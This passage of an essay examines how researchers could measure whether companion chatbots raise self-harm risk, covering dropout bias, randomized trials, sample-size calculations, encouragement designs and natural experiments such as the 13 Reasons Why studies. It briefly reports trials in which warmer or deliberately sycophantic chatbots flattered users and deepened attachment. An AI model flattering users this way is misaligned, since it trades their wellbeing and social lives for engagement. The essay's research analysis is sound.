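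The earlier study is more useful as a warning about how researchers measure companionship. Just under 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but slightly more than half described the chatbots in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In the conversations that 244 of them donated, more than 80% of sessions were mainly about emotional or social support. Researchers who relied on people's stated reasons would therefore misclassify many companion users.

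### Who drops out

All three of the larger follow-up studies lost many of their participants. In the second study by Perlis and colleagues, 84% of the people in the first survey had no follow-up. Hedrih reports that of the 2,149 people in Folk and Dunn's study, 979 completed all four surveys and a third completed only one or two. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants.

A study can lose many participants without biasing its comparison. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 chatbot users and 40 of 1,000 non-users harm themselves within a year, and that 40% of the people who do not harm themselves return for the second survey. The table shows what the researchers would find if people who harm themselves returned less often.

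| Share of those who harmed themselves who return | Rate found among users | Rate found among non-users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% in both groups | 15 of 391 (3.8%) | 10 of 394 (2.5%) |
| 25% of users, 40% of non-users | 15 of 391 (3.8%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |

In the first case, both measured rates of self-harm are too low, but the results still correctly show users harming themselves about one and a half times as often as non-users. In the second case, the harm no longer appears in the results. Dropout can hide the harm when it depends on the combination of chatbot use and self-harm, for instance because users in crisis delete the app and ignore messages about it.

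Zhang and colleagues give an unusually full account of the people who dropped out. Of the 743 they lost, about 700 were no longer active on Prolific, so the team could not contact them. More than 90% of those who were still active completed the second survey. This is more reassuring than if most people had refused, but people may leave Prolific because they have found a job or are too ill to continue.

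People with lower well-being at the start were more likely to return for the second survey, whereas researchers usually worry that such people will drop out. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but if the first figure includes everyone who took that survey, part of the decline reflects who came back. The heaviest users were less likely to return, so the study provides the least information about the people who cause most concern.

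To correct for this, the team used a method devised by the economist James Heckman, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results to account for it. The method works best with a factor that affects whether people return but has no other connection to the outcome. The team could use the number of Prolific tasks people had already completed, since experienced participants returned much more often. But the correction can't show what happened after the first survey to people who didn't return. If a user became suicidal in month six and never logged in again, their answers to the first questionnaire wouldn't reveal it.

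The team recorded zero engagement for the 108 people who returned for the follow-up but had stopped using the chatbots. Some may have stopped because their lives had improved, which would make it look as if avoiding chatbots raises well-being. The results were similar when the team excluded these people, so the main findings did not depend on them.

### Nobody has followed users to see who self-harms

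*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review published in August 2026, found no research that had followed young people to learn how chatbots affect their risk of suicide, or whether they later seek help or treatment. No such study of young people or adults appears to have come out since.

Two papers from November 2026 address related questions. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden (2026)* surveyed 202 people with mental health concerns, about half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. It questioned them only once. When the researchers analyzed how chatbots' behavior related to how people fared, they controlled for active suicidal thoughts and self-injury, which would hide any harm chatbots caused by making people more suicidal. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use (2026)* followed 114 people for a year after a five-week experiment, with problematic use of AI as its main outcome.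 A study of that size would include too few episodes of self-harm to compare groups, even if it recorded them.

Other evidence suggests that distress can come first. Nagata and colleagues cite a large study in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, partly because people were looking for company or escape. But *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions (2025)* found more suicidal language in Reddit posts after people had begun using companions, though posts are an uncertain guide to what people think or do.

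The protocol for the trial in teenagers used hospital and death records as well as questionnaires to count self-harm, so the results would still include people who stopped answering. None of the studies in this table counted self-harm.

| Study | Exposure | Outcome | Lost to follow-up | What it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perlis and colleagues, January 2026 | Any AI use, by frequency | Depression score | No follow-up | No direction of cause. A very large average gap between daily users and others is unlikely. |
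| Perlis and colleagues, May 2026 | Any AI use, several times a week or more | Change in depression score within seven months | 84% | An average worsening of more than about 0.6 points out of 27, if those lost resembled those who stayed. |
| Folk and Dunn | Chatbot use for social purposes | Emotional isolation and social connection | 54% missed at least one of four surveys | Nothing for certain, but it counts against the view that loneliness only follows chatbot use. |
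| Character.AI users questioned once, described by Stanford HAI | Intensity of use, companionship and disclosure | Well-being | No follow-up | No direction of cause. |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same three measures, among existing users | Well-being after a year | 63% | A large average effect of earlier use that does not depend on continued use, if those lost resembled those who stayed. |

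## Randomized trials: what can be assigned, for how long, and with how many people

The people in these follow-up studies chose whether to use chatbots and how much. In a randomized trial, the researchers assign this at random, as if tossing a coin for each participant.

In the invented example of 1,000 teenagers, harmless chatbots looked dangerous because the 200 depressed teenagers were more likely to use them. If a coin toss had decided who used one, each group of 500 would have included about 100 depressed teenagers, and about 30 people in each group, or 6%, would have harmed themselves. The false gap would disappear even if nobody asked about depression. Randomization also roughly balances family trouble, temperament and anything else that existed before the toss. It removes reverse causation too, because a teenager's mood can't affect which group they are assigned to.

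Random assignment can still leave the groups unequal by chance, especially if they are small. After being assigned, people may drop out or ignore their instructions. Randomization also doesn't affect who volunteers, how long the trial lasts or whether the researchers chose a sensible outcome.

### Boys' television and two months of Grand Theft Auto

In an experiment published in 1971, Seymour Feshbach and Robert Singer controlled the television viewing of about 400 boys in private boarding schools and residential homes for six weeks. Some boys watched mainly violent programmes and others mainly non-violent ones, for at least six hours a week, while staff rated their behaviour every day. In the residential homes, the boys who watched non-violent programmes were more aggressive. In the private schools, the programmes made little difference. Feshbach and Singer suggested that violent stories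 helped some boys work off aggressive impulses in fantasy.

Critics had a simpler explanation, which was that most of the boys preferred violent programmes and those who lost their favourites were annoyed. Some complained so much about missing *Batman* that the researchers let them watch it. The staff who rated the boys also knew what each was watching. And because the boys lived together, a resentful boy in one group could draw a boy from the other into a fight and raise his aggression score. When William Wells repeated the experiment soon afterwards, he did not find the same surprising result. A trial that took companion chatbots away from people who loved them could go wrong in the same way, by measuring their reaction to the loss.

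Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, avoided this problem by recruiting 90 adults who had played few or no video games in the previous six months. They randomly assigned them to play the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V*, the peaceful game *The Sims 3* or no game for eight weeks. The *Grand Theft Auto* players averaged 35 hours and the *Sims* players 32. In earlier experiments, people had typically played for about 15 minutes and been tested immediately afterward. Kühn and colleagues waited at least a day after the last session, and tested everyone again two months later, to look for lasting changes.

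The researchers compared the groups in four ways on each of 52 measures, including aggression, empathy and depression. About ten of those 208 tests should have reached the usual 5% threshold by chance alone, so the researchers used a much stricter threshold of 0.024%, and none of the tests met it.

This is good evidence against large harmful effects in adults, but the paper goes further and calls it strong evidence against harmful effects. After 13 people dropped out, each group had about 25. Comparing the final scores of two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is at least 0.8, or about 1.3 at the stricter threshold. The earlier surveys of violent games and aggression found a correlation equivalent to a d of 0.43. Testing people both before and after the eight weeks makes the comparison more precise, but probably not precise enough to rule out an effect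 of that size. The team also excluded people with psychological problems, who may be most at risk.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In one of the largest chatbot trials, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

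This made nine groups, all of which used ChatGPT. Over the month, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but every group used a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

The differences between the groups were small. People assigned to personal topics ended up about 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than people who chose their own topics, but they were less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. More worryingly, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less and were more dependent. But the researchers had set only a minimum time, and participants decided how far to exceed it. Their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. A bad month might have led someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and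 to feel lonelier. So although this result comes from a randomized trial, it is no better evidence of cause than a result from a follow-up survey.

Fang and colleagues found that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time with ChatGPT. But people assigned to the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Because the assignment changed how long people used it, controlling for time could hide part of the effect or create a false one.

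The largest problem is that only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. The researchers excluded people who missed the daily task three days in a row, sent too few messages or did not keep to their assigned type of chatbot. If lonely people found typing dull and gave up, but kept going when they had a voice to talk to, the remaining text users would be less lonely than the remaining voice users, even if neither version had affected anyone. The safest approach is to analyze everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards.

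### Warmer and colder chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) lost far fewer participants. The study recruited 2,028 British adults for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 reached the final session. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later, for a total of 3,534 participants.

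The team used a steering vector, an adjustment to the numbers inside a language model that pushes its replies in a chosen direction. They made five versions of Llama 3.1, whose replies ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned participants to one of these versions, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory.

After four weeks, people with the warmer versions had the same emotional health on average as people with the colder ones (estimated difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). Memory made no difference either. People assigned to emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the warmer versions made people more attached. Those users were sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and more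 inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

Kirk and colleagues also report signs of "dependency formation" in 23% of participants, with one extra case for every 23 people who had a warmer version of the chatbot instead of a colder one. They counted anyone whose liking for the chatbot fell over the month while their wanting rose, however slightly. "Wanting" meant how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over, and it rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. People can feel sad at the end of a holiday without being dependent on it. Still, the random assignment makes it likely that warmth caused some of this attachment, which the follow-up studies could not establish.

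In separate tests over a slightly wider range of settings, the model's sycophancy score also rose with warmth, from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. The trial therefore can't show whether people became attached to the warmth or the flattery. It also had no randomly assigned group without a chatbot. The people who had only one session came from the same pool of volunteers, but they were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

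Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues tested sycophancy more directly by assigning people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks, as *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) reports. People given the more sycophantic chatbots were less satisfied with their in-person social life afterwards and more likely to return to the chatbot. The trial included a group without AI, but the main results compare the two kinds of chatbot.

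### Chatbots against word games and strangers

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano found no overall difference between Replika and word games, but the trial was small. Of its 183 participants, 155 finished, about 78 in each group. A trial of that size can detect a d of about 0.45, so it could easily have missed a small effect. After one and two weeks, the Replika group had a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to, but the difference was no longer significant by the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the stronger wish as a greater desire to connect with other people, but it could equally mean that people felt more in need of support.

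The researchers had predicted that vulnerable people would report larger effects on their social lives. To test this, they compared 31 Replika users who had more mental health problems, more loneliness and lower self-esteem with the other 47, and found that the vulnerable group did not report larger effects. The researchers deserve credit for making the prediction in advance, but 31 people are too few to show whether it was right. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a final survey had continued using the chatbot, while 62% of the word-game players had continued playing. This is some evidence that people who had to be asked to use Replika do not quickly get hooked on it, but they may be quite unlike those who seek it out.

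UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-year university students. Each student did one of three things every day for two weeks: text another student they didn't know, talk to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Sam was no better than the journal for loneliness, though students were in a less negative mood after talking to it. The researchers warn that this doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

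Julian De Freitas, in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, objects that the pairs of students had briefly met in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. In an earlier experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. But they measured how lonely people felt at the time, and the relief did not build up over a week of daily use. The two results are reasonably consistent if a chatbot makes people feel better for an evening without making them less lonely in general.

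### Who was missing from these trials

None of these four trials recruited schoolchildren, although the best-known lawsuits concern teenagers. Most of the participants were paid volunteers who could keep up a daily task for weeks, which someone in a severe crisis often can't do. Fang and colleagues' rules would have removed from the results anyone who became suicidal and stopped answering for three days. Guingrich and Graziano asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive. This was a sensible privacy precaution, but it also discouraged the conversations that cause the most concern.

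As in the second study by Perlis and colleagues, an average can hide severe harm to a few people. If a warm chatbot had lowered the emotional health of one user in 100 by three standard deviations, the average would have dropped by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error reported by Kirk and colleagues. About 800 people had the warmer versions, so one in 100 would be about eight people.

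The trials were also too short and too small to count self-harm directly. The table assumes that 1% of participants would harm themselves in a year if they had never joined.

| Trial | Comparison | People and length | Expected number who self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and three kinds of topic | 981 for four weeks | 0.8 |
| Kirk and colleagues, daily conversations | Five degrees of warmth, two kinds of topic, memory or none | 2,028 for four weeks | 1.6 |
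| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Replika or word games | 183 for three weeks | 0.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot, human stranger or journal | 296 for two weeks | 0.1 |

Across the four trials, we would expect two or three people to harm themselves even if chatbots had no effect, and about five if chatbots doubled the risk.

### How many people a trial would need

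A standard formula gives the number of people that each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the risks in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Suppose that a chatbot raises the yearly risk of self-harm by half, from 1% to 1.5%. Then

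n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.014775) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700 people in each group.

For deaths by suicide, an increase of half from 15 per 100,000 a year gives

n = 7.84 × 0.000375 / 0.000075² ≈ 523,000 people in each group.

A trial of deaths would therefore need to follow more than a million people for a year. In both calculations, the expected number of events is roughly 195, about 78 in one group and 117 in the other. The number of events matters far more than the number of people, so a trial must be much larger when the outcome is rarer or the follow-up is shorter.

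| A 50% rise in risk | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| Self-harm in a high-risk group, from 10% to 15% in a year | 680 |
| Self-harm in a mixed group, from 1% to 1.5% in a year | 7,700 |
| Self-harm in the same mixed group, followed for only four weeks | 102,000 |
| Suicide, from 15 to 22.5 per 100,000 in a year | 523,000 |

Dropout raises these numbers. If a year-long trial kept the same share of its participants as Fang and colleagues did, it would have to enrol about 20,000 people in each group to finish with 7,700. The extra participants would restore the precision of the result, but they would not correct any bias caused by differences between the people who left and those who stayed.

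A trial in a high-risk group looks much more practical, but assigning a possibly dangerous product is hardest to defend there. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning something that might make people safer.

### Randomizing safeguards

Millions of people already use companion chatbots, so a company could add a new safeguard for a random half of those who agree to take part and leave the product as it is for the rest. With the safeguard, the chatbot might flatter less, stop a role-play when a user hints at suicide, or urge people to contact someone they trust. Nobody would receive a more dangerous product than the one they had already chosen. The trial would also give legislators the comparison they need between the product with and without the safeguard.

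Such safeguards may not work. Chatbots given the safety instruction that Mock and colleagues tested still missed indirect signs of suicide risk. A safeguard could also backfire. A user who gets a crisis number and then a refusal to continue might feel rejected or switch to a product with weaker safeguards.

If users with the safeguard harmed themselves less, the trial would show that the ordinary version had caused some self-harm compared with the safer one, which is a narrower finding than "chatbots cause self-harm". If there were no difference, the trial would show that this safeguard did not help much, but the product could still be unsafe because the safeguard might have failed to remove a real danger.

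Researchers should measure self-harm outside the chatbot, with the same questionnaires and hospital records for both groups. A safeguard that asks people about suicidal thoughts will uncover more of them, so a company that counted alarming messages might conclude that the safeguard had made things worse. An independent committee should watch the results and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. A company can't ethically withhold a safeguard that it already has good reason to think saves lives. If it can't give the safeguard to everyone at once, it could do so in random order over several months and compare people who already have it with those still waiting.

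### Encouraging people to stop

Researchers can also encourage a random half of existing users to stop or cut down, perhaps with a small payment or help finding other company. Everyone remains free to ignore the advice. Encouraging people to stop is easier to justify than making them start. In a five-week study that Guingrich and Graziano describe, Mohit Chandra and colleagues instead encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about personal matters for ten minutes a day, and asked another 60 to carry on as usual. The encouraged group became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them.

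Many people will not do what the researchers suggest, but the effect can still be estimated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial has two groups of 10,000 users, and that the yearly risk of self-harm is 1.5% for people who keep using the chatbot and 1% for those who stop.

| | Encouraged to stop | Not encouraged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop using the chatbot | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Continue | 6,000 | 9,000 |
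| Harm themselves among those who stop | 40 | 10 |
| Harm themselves among those who continue | 90 | 135 |
| Harm themselves in total | 130 (1.30%) | 145 (1.45%) |

It would be a mistake to compare the people who stopped with those who continued, because they chose for themselves, and those who find it easy to stop may have been better off to begin with. The fair comparison is between everyone in the encouraged group and everyone in the other. That difference is 0.15 percentage points, which is small because the encouragement changed the behaviour of only 30% of people. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of stopping:

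0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 percentage points.

This is the right answer, since the risk was 1.5% with the chatbot and 1% without it. The method assumes that the encouragement affects self-harm only by getting people to stop using the chatbot, which would be false if the payment or the extra company cheered them up directly. It also assumes that nobody reacts to the advice by using the chatbot more. Even if both assumptions hold, the answer applies only to the 30% who stopped because of the encouragement. That group probably wouldn't include the most attached users, who may be in the most danger.

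Partial compliance also means the trial needs more people. To detect a fall from 1.45% to 1.30%, it would need about 94,500 people in each group, 12 times as many as if everyone had complied.

The effects of stopping may also not be the reverse of the effects of starting. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) give the example of smokers who quit for two weeks. They become irritable and gain weight, so researchers running a short trial might conclude that smoking is good for people. A user who loses a beloved companion chatbot could likewise feel much worse for a few weeks but better after a year. Researchers should therefore follow participants well beyond the first month, and they should offer gradual reductions because an abrupt break might be dangerous for some people.

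### The antidepressant precedent

Researchers can also combine the rare events from many small trials, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did when it investigated whether antidepressants made some young people suicidal. Depression leads people both to take antidepressants and to think about suicide, so a survey of patients had the same problem as a survey of chatbot users. The trials avoided this problem because patients were randomly assigned to take a drug or a placebo.

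In 2006, Tarek Hammad and two FDA colleagues published the analysis, which covered 24 trials with about 4,600 young patients. The drug companies had described suicidal events inconsistently, so specialists at Columbia University first reclassified them all without knowing who had taken the drug. Nobody in the trials had died by suicide, but suicidal thoughts or behaviour were about twice as common with the drugs as with a placebo (risk ratio 1.95, 95% interval 1.28 to 2.98). The absolute risk rose by about two percentage points, or one extra patient in 50. In depression trials of the most common type of antidepressant, the risk ratio was 1.66 (1.02 to 2.68).

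Only one of the trials had shown a significant increase by itself, with a ratio of 4.62 and a confidence interval from 1.02 to 20.92. Most were too small to detect such an increase reliably. By the sample-size formula, a trial needs about 1,100 people in each group to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, but these trials averaged about 190 people across all groups. Another pooled analysis from the same year found self-harm or other suicidal events in 71 of 1,487 depressed young people who took antidepressants (4.8%) and 38 of 1,254 who took a placebo (3.0%). None of the differences was significant when suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and self-harm were analyzed separately.

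Some doubts remained because, according to Psychiatric Times, the trials generally left out patients who were suicidal at the time, and some researchers suggested that the drugs had made patients more communicative and so more likely to mention suicidal thoughts. Chatbots could likewise make their users more likely to mention such thoughts.

In 2004, the FDA required a prominent warning on antidepressants without waiting for proof that the drugs had caused a death. Young people could still be better off taking the drugs, despite the finding of harm. NEJM Clinician's *Slightly increased risk for suicidal ideation with antidepressant use* describes a later analysis of 27 trials, in which 61% of depressed young patients improved with a drug and 50% with a placebo.

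Chatbot researchers can't do the same analysis yet because existing trials made such different comparisons that a combined number would have no clear meaning. Pooling could become possible if researchers running future trials asked all participants the same questions about self-harm, including the control group and people who dropped out, and published the counts even when they were zero. These questions would cost little to add, but researchers would also need a plan for helping anyone who reported being in danger.

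### Effects that spread between people

Bak-Coleman and colleagues have a more basic objection to trials of individuals. They compare society to an electricity grid. If researchers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they raise it at many, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. Either way, the substations with raised demand fare the same as the others, and the researchers wrongly conclude that demand doesn't cause blackouts.

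Researchers who run trials normally assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on what other people were assigned. This is false on social media, because people see what their friends post and share. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no social media trial that assigned whole networks of friends and family together, and they argue that results from trials of individuals can differ even in direction from the society-wide effect.

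The objection is weaker for chatbots and self-harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that trials suit individual outcomes that don't depend on other people, and a conversation with a chatbot is usually private. If the alleged harm is that a chatbot encouraged a user's despair over several weeks, assigning different chatbots to different users is a fair test, whatever their friends are doing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also recommend testing specific design features, as a trial of safeguards would, instead of asking whether a whole technology is good or bad.

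But self-harm can spread among teenagers who know one another, and a trial that randomizes individuals could miss harm to teenagers whose friends have stopped confiding in them. To detect such effects, researchers would have to randomize whole schools, for instance by offering half of them a programme that encourages pupils to rely less on chatbots.

Such a trial needs more people because pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another, so each additional pupil adds less information. If 1% of the variation in self-harm lies between schools, and each school has 200 pupils in the trial, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.01, or about three. Each group would then need about 23,000 pupils in 116 schools, rather than 7,700 pupils. This assumes that every pupil follows the programme. If it changed the habits of only 30% of them, each group would need more than a thousand schools.

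## Using product changes and other outside events as natural experiments

A trial large enough to detect an effect on self-harm would need thousands of volunteers, but a company or government can, in a single day, change what millions of people use. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Researchers can treat an outside event like this as a natural experiment because it changes people's exposure regardless of their state of mind.

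### Subtracting one change from another

Self-harm rates also vary with the seasons and from year to year, so comparing teenagers before and after a ban isn't enough. Researchers usually take the change among those teenagers and subtract the change in a similar group that kept its access, a method called difference-in-differences. The table uses invented numbers of hospital visits for self-harm per 10,000 users.

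| | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users aged 16 and 17, who lose access | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| Users aged 18 and 19, who keep it | 50 | 55 | +5 |

The estimated effect of the ban is −3 − 5 = −8 visits per 10,000 users.

Difference-in-differences assumes that without the ban, visits among the younger users would have risen by five, as they did in the other group, and reached 65. A researcher who looked only at the younger users would conclude that the ban had prevented three visits. Comparing the two groups only after the ban would show slightly more self-harm among users who had lost the chatbot, and the researcher might blame the ban.

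The comparison still works if the younger users start with more visits, as they do here. But it assumes that, without the ban, visits would have changed by the same amount in both groups, and nobody can check that directly. Researchers can check whether visits in the two groups changed together before the ban. It is reassuring if they did, but something else may still affect only one group at the same time as the ban. If schools started a counselling programme that autumn and it prevented four visits among the younger users, half of the ban's apparent effect would be due to the counselling.

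"Parallel" can also mean that both groups would have changed by the same percentage, rather than by the same number of visits. The rise from 50 to 55 is 10%. A 10% rise among the younger users would have taken them to 66, so the ban would have prevented nine visits instead of eight. The two estimates differ more when the groups start further apart.

### The arrival of television

In the early 1970s the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams learned that a small Canadian town was about to get television for the first time. Its position in a valley had blocked the signal. Williams's team called the town Notel and compared it with two similar towns, Unitel (which already had one channel) and Multitel (which had several). They watched children in school playgrounds shortly before television reached Notel in 1973, and again two years later. Among the 45 children observed both times, physical aggression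 more than doubled in Notel and changed little in the other two towns, according to Williams's 1986 book.

Notel had no television because its valley blocked reception, not because of families' views on child-rearing, which makes this better evidence than most surveys. But only one town changed, and the 45 children were spread across three towns, about 15 in each. One rough newcomer, or a teacher who stopped keeping order at break, could have caused much of the difference. Before television arrived, Notel's children were also about as aggressive as those in the other two towns, who had grown up with it, which is puzzling if television makes children aggressive. When satellite television reached the remote island of St Helena in 1995, Tony Charlton and colleagues found no rise in playground aggression.

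The psychiatrist Brandon Centerwall applied the same idea to whole countries. South Africa had no television until 1975, because its government would not allow it. Between 1945 and 1974, the homicide rate rose by 93% among white Americans and by 92% in Canada, but fell by 7% among white South Africans. Centerwall argued that television harms young children most, so homicides increase 10 to 15 years later, when those children have grown up. The rate among white South Africans rose steeply after television arrived. Centerwall estimated that the United States would have about 10,000 fewer homicides a year without television.

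In 1997 Franklin Zimring and Gordon Hawkins looked at four more countries, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and found that homicide had not risen as television spread. Jensen (2001) tested whether changes in close personal relationships explained the original pattern better than television did, and concluded that the link between television and homicide was spurious. The American homicide rate also fell by more than 40% during the 1990s, although violent programmes were still widely available.

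Centerwall considered several rival explanations, including economic ones, and rejected them. The weakness of his study was that it compared only three countries. Although millions of people lived in them, they provided only three observations for this purpose, and the United States and Canada have so much in common that they hardly count as separate observations. A chatbot ban that affects two million teenagers on one day is likewise a single event, and the large number of users can't make up for that.

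### Fewer assaults on violent-film weekends

Film releases provide many more events, because new films come out almost every week. In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, Dahl and DellaVigna (2008) studied cinema audiences and police reports of assaults in the United States from 1995 to 2004. On some weekends as many as 12 million people watched strongly violent films such as *Hannibal*, and on others almost nobody did.

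Assaults fell when violent films drew large audiences. For each extra million people who watched a strongly violent film, assaults fell by 1.3% between 6 p.m. and midnight and by 1.9% between midnight and 6 a.m. Mildly violent films such as *Spider-Man* had similar effects (1.1% and 2.1%), while non-violent films had no significant effect. Dahl and DellaVigna estimated that violent films prevented about 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. They found no increase in assaults over the next three weeks, so the films seem unlikely to have merely postponed the violence.

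Rain was one possible confounder, since it sends people to the cinema and keeps them off the streets. The researchers controlled for weather and for popular television broadcasts. They also used the audience a week later to predict each weekend's audience, because attendance shrinks at a fairly regular rate after a film opens. Rain on the day itself doesn't affect this prediction. The result held up after these adjustments.

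The most likely explanation is that violent films attract the people most prone to assault and keep them off the street while they watch. Young households were over-represented by a factor of about 2.2 in the audience for strongly violent films and 1.4 for non-violent ones. American cinemas also seldom served alcohol, and the drop was about one and a half times as large for assaults that involved drink or drugs.

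Violent films can reduce assaults when they open even though people in laboratory experiments usually behave more aggressively after a violent clip. The two results can both be true because the studies compare violent films with different things. Suppose that 100,000 young men would commit 20 assaults on a Saturday night if they watched a comedy, 25 if they watched a violent film and 40 if they went out drinking. An experimenter who compared the two films would find that violence on the screen causes five extra assaults. A researcher who studied what happens when a violent film opens and draws those men away from the bars would find 15 fewer assaults.

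Dahl and DellaVigna saw indirect signs of the laboratory effect in their data. Strongly violent films drew more young men than mildly violent ones, so they should have reduced late-night assaults more, but the reduction was slightly smaller. Perhaps the violence aroused some viewers. But the gap is only about a tenth of a percentage point, which is weak evidence. The study also couldn't test what happens to a boy who watches violent films for ten years.

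A study of a chatbot ban compares using a chatbot with whatever users do instead. If a trial found that a flattering chatbot was worse than a plain one, and a later ban on both was followed by more self-harm, the two findings would not conflict.

### *13 Reasons Why*

On 31 March 2017 Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama series about the suicide of a 17-year-old girl. Mental health organisations warned that it might lead vulnerable viewers to imitate her. Netflix released it everywhere at once, so there was no group of American teenagers without access to use as a comparison. *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) therefore used an interrupted time series. It modelled the trend and seasonal pattern in monthly suicides from January 2013 onwards, and looked for a departure from that pattern after the release.

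Among 10- to 17-year-olds, the suicide rate in April 2017 was 28.9% higher than the model predicted (95% interval 9% to 53%), and higher than in any other month of the five years. There was no significant increase among adults. Bridge and colleagues also used homicide as a negative control, because a bad year for young people might raise both suicides and homicides, but the series should affect only suicides. Homicides of young people did not depart from their trend.

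The researchers estimated 195 extra suicides between April and December, with a 95% interval of 168 to 222. That interval is much too narrow. It is what one gets by treating 195 as a simple count of deaths (195 ± 1.96 × √195), but 195 is the difference between about 1,346 actual deaths and a forecast of about 1,151. Chance variation in the 1,346 deaths alone would give a range of roughly 123 to 267, and the forecast could also be wrong.

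Two other results did not fit the theory. Bridge and colleagues had expected girls to be most affected, because the main character is a girl, but the increase was statistically significant only among boys. The rate was also already unusually high in March, when the series had been available for no more than one day.

*Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (Romer, 2020) used the same monthly figures but removed the long-term trend differently. The April rise among boys remained, but it was no larger than the rise in March, and there was no significant increase over the following three months. Suicide among males aged 15 to 19 had risen by 20% between 2016 and 2017, which Romer thought was far too much for one television series to explain. In Romer's view, the original forecast had missed this trend, so deaths that would have happened anyway looked like an effect of the series.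 Among girls, Romer found a small rise in April alone. It was not significant, but Romer considered it more convincing than the boys' result because it came at the right time and in the expected group.

Bridge and colleagues replied in *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis* that Netflix had been showing trailers throughout March, that their models did include the long-term trend, and that Romer's left out seasonal effects. They had also decided in advance how to deal with March, and their results were similar whether they excluded it or counted it as part of the exposure. On the result for boys, they noted that a male character in the series also attempts suicide. Romer responded in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, repeating that the increase before the release was as large as the one after it.

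The rise in March is the strongest reason to doubt that the series caused harm. If the trailers explain it, a few minutes of advertising did about as much harm as 13 hour-long episodes, which is hard to believe. Still, Romer's analysis doesn't show that the series was harmless, because an unrelated rise in March could have ended just as the series caused another in April. Romer suggested using weekly figures, which could show whether there were two separate peaks.

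Later work gives the series' critics some support. In *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) combined one American and one Canadian study of young people's deaths and found an increase of 18% (9% to 27%), even after treating March separately. The Canadian figures are more valuable because the American study used largely the same deaths as Bridge and colleagues. Two members of the team had led the original studies, and they acknowledged that publication bias was likely in this field.

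One side could choose a model that treated the extra deaths as part of a trend, the other could choose a model that did not, and both choices were defensible. A single event with no unaffected group to compare against leaves a lot of room for such disagreement.

### News of celebrity deaths

The evidence is better for real deaths, because there have been many of them, on dates unrelated to the public's mood. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, used the better 20 of the 31 studies it found in its main analyses. Across 14 of these, suicides rose by an average of 13% (8% to 18%) after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. The typical study followed events for four weeks.

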